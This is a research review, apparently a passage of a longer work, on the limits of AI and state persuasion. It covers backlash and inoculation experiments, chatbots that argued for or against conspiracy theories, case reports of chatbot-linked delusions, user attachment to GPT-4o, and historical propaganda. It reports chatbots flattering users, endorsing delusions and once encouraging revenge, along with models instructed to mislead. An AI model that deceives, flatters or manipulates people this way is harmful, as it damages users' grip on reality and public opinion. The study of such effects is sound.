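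A large number of converts may still be a small share of the population. If a hundred million people who opposed a position used an AI assistant that argued for it, a one-percentage-point effect would convert a million of them. That could decide an election, but if 30 per cent of a country accepted its ruler's right to govern, a one-point gain would raise that to only 31 per cent.

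## Experiments on backlash, inoculation and competing messages

People sometimes respond to a message by moving away from the position it argues for, which researchers call backlash. They may also resist because someone warned them and showed them a weak version of the argument beforehand (inoculation), or because they hear a rival's case. Backlash would be the worst of these for a powerful persuader, since a bigger campaign would do its cause more harm.

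### Whether arguments backfire

In 2005 and 2006, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had American students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim. Some versions included a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more convinced that it did. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) called this a "backfire effect", and many people took it as proof that correcting a false belief strengthens it. Nyhan (2021) rejected that interpretation in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*. The effect had appeared in only two of the five experiments, and later research suggested it was extremely rare.

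Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested opinions as well as factual beliefs in three experiments with nearly 4,000 Americans. They recorded people's views on gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty, then showed them evidence or arguments. Backlash would mean, for example, that opponents of gun control became more opposed after reading evidence in its favour. Of the 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the information, although only 11 were statistically significant.

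The death-penalty experiment reused materials from a 1979 study in which supporters and opponents both reported becoming more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock added versions in which all the evidence pointed one way. On a seven-point scale, belief in deterrence was about one point higher among people who read two reports that executions deter crime than among people who read two reports of the opposite. The difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents.

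Evidence can also fail to persuade people. Guess and Coppock ran the gun-control experiment shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, during a heated national debate, and the evidence barely changed which policies people wanted.

An average can hide backlash among some people. If 70 people move 5 points towards a message and 30 move 5 points away, the average still rises by 2 points. Guess and Coppock looked for backlash in groups defined by party, ideology and strength of opinion and found none, but they accept that some individuals may have moved away from the message. They also suspected that bitter political conflict might cause backlash even though their experiments had not.

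*Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) supports that suspicion. In two experiments, 6,020 Americans considered information about President Obama's health-care law. When nothing had provoked them, Democrats and Republicans changed their opinions in the same direction. When Kim first stirred up their dislike of the other party, or put insults into the message, they gave less weight to unwelcome information and more to welcome information, and the two parties ended up further apart. An AI can easily avoid insults, but it cannot choose the setting. A population under bombardment, or one offered money for land it holds sacred, is presumably much angrier from the start than the participants in these experiments were after being provoked.

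### Resentment and mobilisation

A persuader can make people angry and still change their minds. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) imagines a progressive American whose uncle argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. The listener's liking for the uncle falls from 90 to 8 on a 100-point scale, but support for other border security measures rises from 20 to 25. Support for the wall itself drops from 2 to 1, because the listener now associates it more closely with people like the uncle. The numbers are invented, but the example separates attitudes toward the speaker, the broader issue and the specific proposal, which people often lump together when they talk about backlash. A good argument from an enemy might similarly fail because the enemy's support discredits the proposal.

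Resentment matters most to a ruler who wants legitimacy, but it is unclear how much resentment the use of AI provokes. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment with about 4,450 Americans, some of whom read about deceptive AI use by a Democratic or Republican candidate. Partisans disapproved when their own side did it but did not like their party any less, and independents did not penalise either party. However, participants only read about deception, and most already had firm opinions of both parties. People might react very differently if they discovered that their own AI assistant had been lying to them for a year.

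Opponents can also organise against a persuader without changing their opinions. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues argue in *Elite Mobilization* that what journalists often describe as a public backlash against advances in gay rights was mostly a reaction led by elites, with no widespread change of opinion. Guess and Coppock cite earlier research by the same group, which found no backlash among the public as a whole or among the groups most likely to show it. A government's AI campaign could likewise make the average citizen slightly more favourable while giving opposition leaders a cause to rally people who already disliked the government. The campaign would then look successful in a survey even if it led to mass protests.

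### Preparing people in advance

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire compared resistance to persuasion with immunity to a virus. He studied truisms, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal, which people believed but had never had to defend. A strong attack greatly weakened these beliefs, but it did much less damage if people had earlier read a weak version of the attack together with a refutation. McGuire's explanation was that people learned from the weak attack that their belief was vulnerable, which gave them a reason to prepare a defence, and learned from the refutation how to do it. The protection also extended to arguments they had not seen before. A 2010 review by John Banas and Stephen Rains put the average benefit at 0.43 standard deviations compared with no preparation.

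Nobody can refute every false claim in advance, so the psychologists Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek focused on techniques that many of them share, such as emotional language and false dilemmas. In their online game *Bad News*, players practise these techniques by running a fake-news operation. In 2022, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues reported showing short videos about manipulation as advertisements on YouTube. When asked within about a day, viewers recognised the techniques roughly 5 percentage points more often than people who had not seen the videos.

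The protection fades. In experiments on *Bad News* led by Rakoen Maertens (2021), it lasted for three months when researchers tested people repeatedly, which probably refreshed their memory. Without repeated tests, the effect was no longer detectable after two months.

Researchers also dispute what people learn from inoculation. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on inoculation games and found that the games made players more suspicious of headlines without making them better at telling true from false. A player might, for example, reject two more false headlines in ten but also two more true ones in ten. A later analysis by Almog Simchon, van der Linden and colleagues pooled a larger set of experiments and instead found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them generally more suspicious.

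A government that only wants to block foreign persuasion may be satisfied if people become suspicious of messages in general, since they would then also doubt true reports of its crimes. But the same suspicion would hurt a government that needs people to believe its own messages.

Most of these experiments used fixed headlines or messages. A chatbot can answer an inoculated person's objections, so inoculation might protect people less against it.

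### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why, and GPT-4 then argued against their reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later, although conspiracy beliefs had been thought especially resistant to evidence. AI's effects on policy opinions fade much faster, perhaps because people keep hearing arguments about policies from both sides, whereas few believers in a conspiracy theory ever hear a detailed case against it.

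In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked. The 1,290 people in the first experiment began at about 82 on a 100-point belief scale.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a close repeat of the 2024 conversation) | 10.9 |
| Told people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
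| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing evidence and reasoning made a detectable difference. In a second experiment, a single message written for the individual had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation.

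The brief version made about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well, which is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades by making many claims. In their data, tripling the number of claims added only about 4 points. On that relation, making a third fewer claims would reduce the effect by about 1.4 points, and *Just the Facts* could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points.

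Belief fell by 8 points even among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world. In the second experiment, 23 per cent of believers moved to the disbelieving side of the scale, compared with 1.5 per cent of those who had discussed something unrelated. Most remained believers, though, and the most committed may not answer online surveys. Many conspiracy theories are also what Mercier calls reflective beliefs, which people seldom act on. Someone who stops believing that astronauts faked the moon landing loses much less than someone who gives up a rebellion in which their brother has died.

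### Using the same method to mislead

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could spread conspiracy theories as well as it refuted them. Each of the 3,996 American participants chose a theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it. The ordinary version worked about as well in both directions. In both experiments, participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and less adversarial than the honest AI's.

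The honest AI did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who talked to it moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who talked to the misleading AI.

The researchers then told the misled participants about the deception, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below its starting level. The lies had not left people resistant to correction, but the conditions for correction were ideal, and few victims of real propaganda get anything similar. The correction came immediately, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and began with an admission of deceit.

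Instructing the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect when promoting conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but it still refuted them about as well. In about 15 per cent of conversations, it failed to promote the theory and often argued against it. In the rest, it could still mislead by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

Newer models differed greatly when instructed to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points, whereas GPT-5.2 usually argued against it and lowered belief by 14. A developer can therefore build an AI that resists this use, but a government that trains its own model has no reason to make it resist.

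### Warnings and labels

Telling people that an AI intends to persuade them gives them the warning part of inoculation without the refutation. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning and 10.9 without it. After adjusting for initial belief, the warning could plausibly have reduced the persuasive effect by as much as 6.1 points or increased it by as much as 2.5, so it may have done nothing or removed more than half of the effect. The British experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a similar disclosure reduced persuasion, which is consistent with that range. A warning probably makes an AI somewhat less persuasive, but people who receive one can still change their minds a good deal.

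A label that merely identifies a message as AI-generated may even help the persuader. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read identical arguments against their own position. They were more open to the arguments when the researchers attributed them to AI, which they considered better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The label seems to matter less in conversations about conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* cites an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025) in which belief fell by a similar amount whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

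People might therefore be more receptive to a hostile government when it speaks through an AI that seems neutral than when it speaks through its own officials. This advantage depends on people misunderstanding the AI's purpose, so telling them who controls it and what the controller wants should protect them more than telling them it is a machine.

### When both sides have AI

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competing frames, which are different ways of presenting the same issue. A hate group's rally, for example, can be presented as a question of free speech or of public safety. In experiments they published in 2007, two equally strong opposing frames left people near the opinions they would have held without either. A strong frame usually beat a weak one, even when people heard the weak one more often. In their 2010 experiments, most people who heard the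 two sides at different times gave more weight to the side they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier message had faded.

In Guess and Coppock's experiment on the minimum wage, opposing messages similarly offset each other. On average, people who watched two videos in favour of raising it said it should be $10.93 an hour, and those who watched two against said $8.67. People who watched one of each said about $9.63, fairly close to the $9.23 chosen by people whose videos took neither side.

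The efforts of two rivals with equally persuasive AI should therefore mostly cancel out if they reach the same people, but they seldom do. Suppose a government's assistant reaches 80 per cent of citizens and a dissident group's chatbot reaches 8 per cent. If each moves its own listeners by 5 points and the effects simply add up, average opinion shifts 3.6 points towards the government. If better AI doubles both effects to 10 points, the shift grows to 7.2 points, even though the two sides are still equally skilled. Equal improvements in AI therefore favour whoever already has the larger audience, which helps a ruler persuade citizens at home and makes it harder for a foreign enemy to sway them.

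Corrections often reach few of the people who saw the original claim, and their effects can fade. Nyhan reports that before the 2016 American election, only 3 per cent of people who read an untrustworthy website's article that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check. After Obama published his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Nyhan argues that politicians and news outlets who keep repeating a falsehood that fits their audience's views can overwhelm a correction that people hear once.

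Accurate arguments may influence what people share more than inaccurate ones do. In the last of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiments, participants wrote a social media post about a conspiracy theory before and after discussing it with an AI, and said how likely they would be to share the post. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, willingness to post in support rose by at most 9 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that bots refuting conspiracy theories could therefore prevail over bots promoting them, even if both are equally good at changing private beliefs.

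Nobody published these posts, and the participants were free to write whatever they liked. They may have held back from spreading conspiracy theories to protect their reputations. Under a repressive government, people have more reason to fear posting accurate criticism of the ruler than repeating an official lie, so the same caution could discourage them from posting the truth.

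## Case reports of people strongly influenced by chatbots

An experiment could find a small average effect even if a few participants changed a great deal. Since 2025, doctors, journalists and lawyers have described people who came to believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that it was conscious, that they had made a historic scientific discovery or that they had a mission to save the world. The popular name for this is "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and most of these cases involve one symptom of it, delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite clear evidence against them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, treats the term as a description, not an established diagnosis.

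### Individual cases

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Substance use had brought on mania, a state of abnormally high energy and confidence. His chatbot had agreed with his delusions and contradicted medical advice. It seems to have reinforced the delusions, but it was not the main cause of the episode.

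*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages meant for him. After six weeks of medication he had improved little, and he had begun to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot probably didn't create the delusion, since he already had it, but it may have slowed his recovery.

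In July 2026 a Californian with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to harm himself (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek real-world help (Dunya News, *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness*, 2026).

All three men had another condition that could explain much of what happened, but not everyone in the larger collections of cases had a known illness. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had gathered from people who felt a chatbot had harmed them and from their relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in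 50 of those. Of the people who reported on themselves, 55 per cent mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. (The form for relatives and friends had no question about this.) In 45 per cent of all the reports, the clinicians suspected that the person had developed a new mental illness.

### How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that delusions develop when a vulnerable person uses a chatbot heavily and the chatbot flatters the user and makes things up. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed more than 390,000 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and praise them. The chatbots attributed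 grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and implied that they were conscious in about a fifth.

Memory may make this worse. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can carry its endorsement of a user's strange idea into the next one instead of reacting to it afresh. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. In most of the reports to the support group that gave a start date, the harm began between April and September 2025. But chatbot use was also growing, which could explain the pattern.

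Unlike a friend, a chatbot is also available all night and will keep discussing the same subject for as long as the user wants. Morrin and colleagues found social isolation in 57 per cent of reports and lost sleep in 16 per cent. Isolation could cause heavy use as well as result from it, since the most common reason people gave for using a chatbot was companionship.

Some psychiatrists suspect that chatbots contribute little to users' delusions. Radio and television have long featured in people's delusions without necessarily causing them, and a user's developing illness might have followed the same course without a chatbot. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this view in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using chat logs from 19 people. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and found that a statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted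 the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

The user initially influenced the chatbot more than the chatbot influenced the user, but the user's influence halved in about 0.5 turns of conversation, compared with 0.8 turns for the chatbot's. The chatbot's messages had their largest cumulative influence, and the largest of any measured, on its own later messages. Users therefore caused most of the sudden increases in delusional talk, but chatbots sustained it because they tended to keep endorsing a delusion once they had endorsed it.

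This evidence is about timing, so it cannot prove cause. If a user's illness was getting worse, the chatbot might respond to hints of a delusion before the user stated it outright, and so seem to lead the user. An experiment could settle this, but deliberately encouraging delusions would be unethical.

*DelusionEval* (2026) gave current chatbots real conversation histories from 18 users who had experienced delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals.

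### How common such cases are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of people who used the chatbot in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

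*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI psychosis is a distinct condition, cautions that the first figure may or may not represent delusions connected with AI. Many people would have had psychosis or mania that week without a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged that detecting something so rare produces false alarms. If its system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, those errors would account for 0.05 per cent of users, most of the reported figure. The system could also have missed people who hid their symptoms.

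*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed an elaborate story of persecution. The share of users affected could be different, because a few heavy users could account for many of the conversations. The figure also measures risk rather than confirmed harm, because the researchers usually could not see what users went on to believe or do. Some users did appear to act on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed.

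In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave positive ratings more often than usual to those with a moderate or severe potential for this or similar harms. A company that trained its chatbot simply to please users might therefore unintentionally make such conversations more common.

Researchers who looked for individual patients have found far fewer. Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large set of psychiatric case notes that identified 38 patients whom a chatbot might have harmed. That may be an undercount, because doctors may not ask about chatbots and patients may not mention them. None of these figures estimates how many people a chatbot has made delusional, and no reliable estimate exists.

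### Attachment to GPT-4o

People can become attached to a chatbot without having delusions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and restored it for paying users within days after many of them protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many also objected to losing the choice of model, and Lai thinks this turned private grievances into a collective campaign for users' rights.

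Protests grew after OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu 2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, with the most activity around the retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Only about 2 per cent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. More than 21,000 people signed a petition (Small 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*), and some users tried to build their own copies (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

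This time OpenAI did not give way. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated could be about 100,000 people. By then the company also faced several lawsuits over deaths allegedly involving the model.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety problem in itself, because it can lead users to oppose a model's withdrawal. That would be serious if the model were dangerous. But neither Lai nor Wu reports that anybody used GPT-4o to organise the protests, and the protesters were angry at the company that owned it. Posting and signing petitions also took little effort, and it is unknown whether devoted users would make a real sacrifice because a chatbot asked them to.

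### Trust in assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that whether a chatbot loses its influence after repeatedly giving bad advice depends on whether people discover the mistakes. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the correct answer with some participants and for a wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded them in the fifth.

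| | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer each time | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Participants did not learn the correct answer | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Without feedback, the two kinds of assistant were about equally persuasive, and any difference could have been due to chance. People's trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the experiment that compared AI advisers with human ones, people relied on the AI 83 per cent of the time and on the humans 65 per cent. Flattery was the persuaders' tactic most strongly linked with success.

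The researchers chose hard questions. People in an earlier trial had answered only 47 per cent of them correctly, so participants had little chance of spotting errors by themselves. Many political claims are equally hard to check. Citizens may never learn whether foreign agents were behind a strike, though they can see at the market whether food is plentiful. A user with a delusion about a secret mission may get no feedback at all, especially after losing touch with friends who would have disagreed.

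### A few followers or one leader

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites the delusion cases as evidence that a superintelligence could easily gather a large following or win over one well-placed leader. According to the essay, people vulnerable to current chatbots are probably more mentally ill than average, but smarter models will probably affect healthier people too.

The case reports support the first step, that a chatbot can strongly influence some people, but they don't show that anyone could choose whom it influences or in what direction. Most of the chatbots seem to have amplified a desire the user already had, such as to be important, loved or proved right. Grandiose beliefs featured in 57 per cent of the reports of delusions that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Kalla's covert chatbot hardly changed users' minds when it argued against what they already thought.

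Even a user's extreme devotion to a chatbot may not serve whoever controls it. One user in Moore and colleagues' collection believed that an AI company had destroyed his AI companion. When he wrote about taking revenge on the company's staff, the chatbot encouraged him. Such influence could contribute to violence, but no AI company would have chosen the target in this case.

A persuader could get round this difficulty by looking for people whose wishes already suited its purpose. If one person in 1,000 is susceptible, a country with 50 million adults would have 50,000 such people, enough to spread propaganda or carry out attacks but far too few to give a ruler general acceptance. If senior officers were as susceptible as everyone else, the chance of finding even one such person among 200 of them would be about 18 per cent.

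The followers would also have to remain useful. One reader of the essay imagined a likeable AI bringing together engineers and security experts who trusted it, but noted that most of the people they had seen declare their love for a chatbot were older women, not the young professionals such a plan would need. That was only an impression, and among the 80 people in Morrin and colleagues' reports whose gender was known, men outnumbered women by about two to one. A stronger objection to the plan is that a third of those reports described a relationship breaking down and 17 per cent described the loss of a job. People in that situation would struggle to recruit others or keep a powerful job.

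But cases reach a support group or a hospital because something has visibly gone wrong. If a chatbot gradually made an official more loyal to a cause while he kept his job and his friends, nobody would report it as harm. The case reports therefore don't rule out influence that is less visible and more useful to the persuader.

The argument is most plausible for a leader who already wants roughly what the persuader wants. The essay suggests that the heads of AI companies would be easy to convince that an AI was benevolent, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and to think highly of what they have helped to build. Likewise, a president who already believes that a war would be short might need only an assistant's agreement to start one. Whoever controlled that assistant could do great damage, although the president would still have advisers and intelligence reports that might contradict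 it. To get a determined enemy commander to surrender, however, the assistant would have to argue against what he wants, and the case reports provide little evidence that a chatbot can do that successfully.

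## Natural experiments and surveys on state propaganda

A government that controls the broadcasters, schools and newspapers can repeat a message for years and punish anyone who contradicts it. Persuaders in election campaigns and AI experiments have never had such advantages, so dictatorships provide the best historical test of whether a ruler can win consent through propaganda.

### German radio before and after 1933

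Dictators do not let researchers choose at random who hears their broadcasts, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which accidents expose some people to a message and not others. One example is the uneven arrival of Fox News in American towns. Similarly, a hill may block a radio signal from reaching one village but not a similar one nearby. If the two villages would otherwise have behaved alike, any later difference between them is the effect of the broadcasts. That condition may not hold, since hills also affect farming, trade and how quickly soldiers arrive. Researchers therefore compare places that are alike in other respects and check whether they differed before the broadcasts began.

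Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used signal strength in this way in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*. From 1929, German governments broadcast political news that favoured them over the Nazis, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive it. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. By the election of 5 March, after five weeks of pro-Nazi broadcasts, the effect had reversed. Later broadcasts brought the party new members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

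The hills were the same before and after the reversal, so a fixed difference between places is unlikely to explain it. But by March 1933 the Nazis were also using the police against their opponents. If this terror was equally severe everywhere, it cannot explain why places with radio differed from places without it. Still, part of radio's effect could have come from people learning through broadcasts that opposition had become dangerous.

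### Speeches and marches

Before 1933 the Nazis had little access to radio and relied heavily on live events. Hitler made 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, before a total audience of at least 4.5 million. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) estimated their effect by comparing changes in the vote within ten kilometres of a speech with changes in similar areas that Hitler had not visited. Most of the estimated effects were smaller than one per cent of eligible voters, and hardly any were distinguishable from zero. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to more than 37 per cent in July 1932, but it rose about as much where Hitler had not spoken.

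The exception was the presidential run-off of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, restricted campaigning to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler hired a plane and made 21 appearances. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise*, these appearances gained Hitler one to two percentage points in the areas he visited, but he still lost. Selb and Munzert knew where the speeches took place but not who attended or read about them, so their method would miss any effect that spread evenly across the country.

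Marches seem to have had larger local effects. In April 1932, 13,000 people took part in two Nazi marches through Hamburg. Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Going Viral* that the party's vote share rose by almost 2 percentage points more along the route than in the least exposed parts of the city. Support also spread to areas whose residents mixed with people from the route. The researchers inferred this mixing from how the 1918 influenza epidemic had moved between neighbourhoods. The spread accounted for up to half of the total effect. The marches may have persuaded people partly by showing them how many of their neighbours were already Nazis.

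### Schools

State propaganda has its longest-lasting effects on people exposed to it as children. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, analysed surveys of 5,300 Germans from 1996 and 2006. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they strongly agreed with each of three hostile claims, such as that Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s qualified, more than twice the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. The oldest of the 1930s group were 15 when the war ended, and the difference was still there fifty years later.

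Nazi doctrine had also reached these children through radio and film. But the effect was no larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or party members per head, so Voigtländer and Voth concluded that schools and the Hitler Youth had probably caused most of it. They had to infer this by elimination because schools changed everywhere, which left no unaffected region for comparison. The same children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, which might have shaped their views, but those experiences do not obviously explain why the effect was largest where anti-Semitic parties had done well before 1914.

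Even so, about nine in ten of this generation were not committed anti-Semites in later life, and hating a minority is different from accepting a government's right to rule. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) offers a closer test of that acceptance, using a Chinese textbook reform. Provinces adopted the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010, so the researchers could compare students who had used them with students who had just missed them. Those taught from the new books thought better of how China is governed and were more sceptical of free markets. Evidence that they behaved differently was mixed.

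### Hate radio in Rwanda

From July 1993 a Rwandan radio station called RTLM combined popular entertainment with hostility to the Tutsi minority. Its founders were extremists from the Hutu majority with close links to the government. During the 1994 genocide, in which at least 500,000 Tutsis died, the station called for their extermination.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared Rwandan villages that could receive the radio station RTLM with villages where hills blocked its signal, and used later prosecutions to measure how many people took part in the violence. It estimated that RTLM accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the total. Reception of another station that did not call for killing had no such effect.

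Much of RTLM's influence was indirect. It added an estimated 6,000 militia members and accomplices in villages that could receive its broadcasts, and 16,000 more through its effects on neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then went to nearby villages and recruited people face to face.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that people who can receive a station don't necessarily listen to it. In the typical village, the signal covered only a tenth of the area. If few people listened, the broadcasts are less likely to have had a large effect, and something else about these villages may explain the violence. Danning also found that radio reception did not help predict violence in villages left out of the analysis. This weakens the case that the broadcasts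 contributed to the violence but doesn't refute it, because an effect that accounted for a tenth of the violence could easily be obscured by other differences between villages.

Researchers also disagree about how the broadcasts worked. The broadcasts may have changed few minds about the Tutsis and instead made it clear to people who already wanted to kill or loot that nobody would punish them. Yanagizawa-Drott accepts that this information was part of the message, and an earlier version of the paper modelled radio as helping attackers coordinate. The political scientist Scott Straus argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) points out that comparing villages cannot disprove this, since the whole country was in that context.

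### Audiences that already lean one way

In 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea, some Ukrainians near the border could still receive Russian television with an ordinary aerial. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas (2018) compared places with and without the signal. Russian television substantially raised the average vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates, apparently by changing people's choices rather than by getting more sympathisers to vote. But as in Germany, the effect depended heavily on the audience.

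| Propaganda | Where people already leaned towards the message | Where they leaned against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi radio after 1933 | More denunciations of Jews | Fewer denunciations |
| Nazi schools and youth groups | About 8 points more committed anti-Semites than in other generations, where anti-Semitic parties had won 10 per cent of the vote before 1914 | About 4 points more, where those parties had won no votes |
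| Nazi marches in Hamburg | Nazi vote rose | Nazi vote fell |
| Russian television in Ukraine | Large gains for pro-Russian parties | Little gain, and some losses |

Three of these four cases include a reversal, whereas Guess and Coppock's survey experiments found that supporters and opponents of a policy moved in the same direction. This may be because the historical studies mostly compare places. A district hostile to the Nazis had trade unions and Communist branches that could organise a response to a march, while a survey respondent reads an argument alone. The historical messages also came from a side that many people feared, and Kim's experiments suggest that hostility makes people less willing to accept unwelcome information.

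The effect of schooling did not reverse even in unfavourable places, perhaps because young children had few settled opinions to defend and could not opt out of lessons. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former Hitler Youth member who recalled that children had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition.

Propaganda works best on people who already sympathise, so it can turn mild supporters into fanatics while the discontented stay as they were or become more hostile. This makes it much easier for a ruler to find enough people willing to carry out a massacre than to win general acceptance.

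### Obedience without belief

People can vote, denounce others or kill without believing the propaganda. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people publicly express a view they do not privately hold. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he borrowed the Czech dissident Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among his onions and carrots. The greengrocer does not care about the slogan, but leaving it out could get him into trouble. His customers cannot tell whether he means it. If every shop has the same sign, each discontented customer may think that hardly anyone else is discontented.

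This suits the ruler until people discover what others really think, at which point open opposition can spread very quickly. It also leaves the ruler badly informed. Citizens who suspect that a state-run AI assistant reports to the police would have good reason to pretend it had convinced them.

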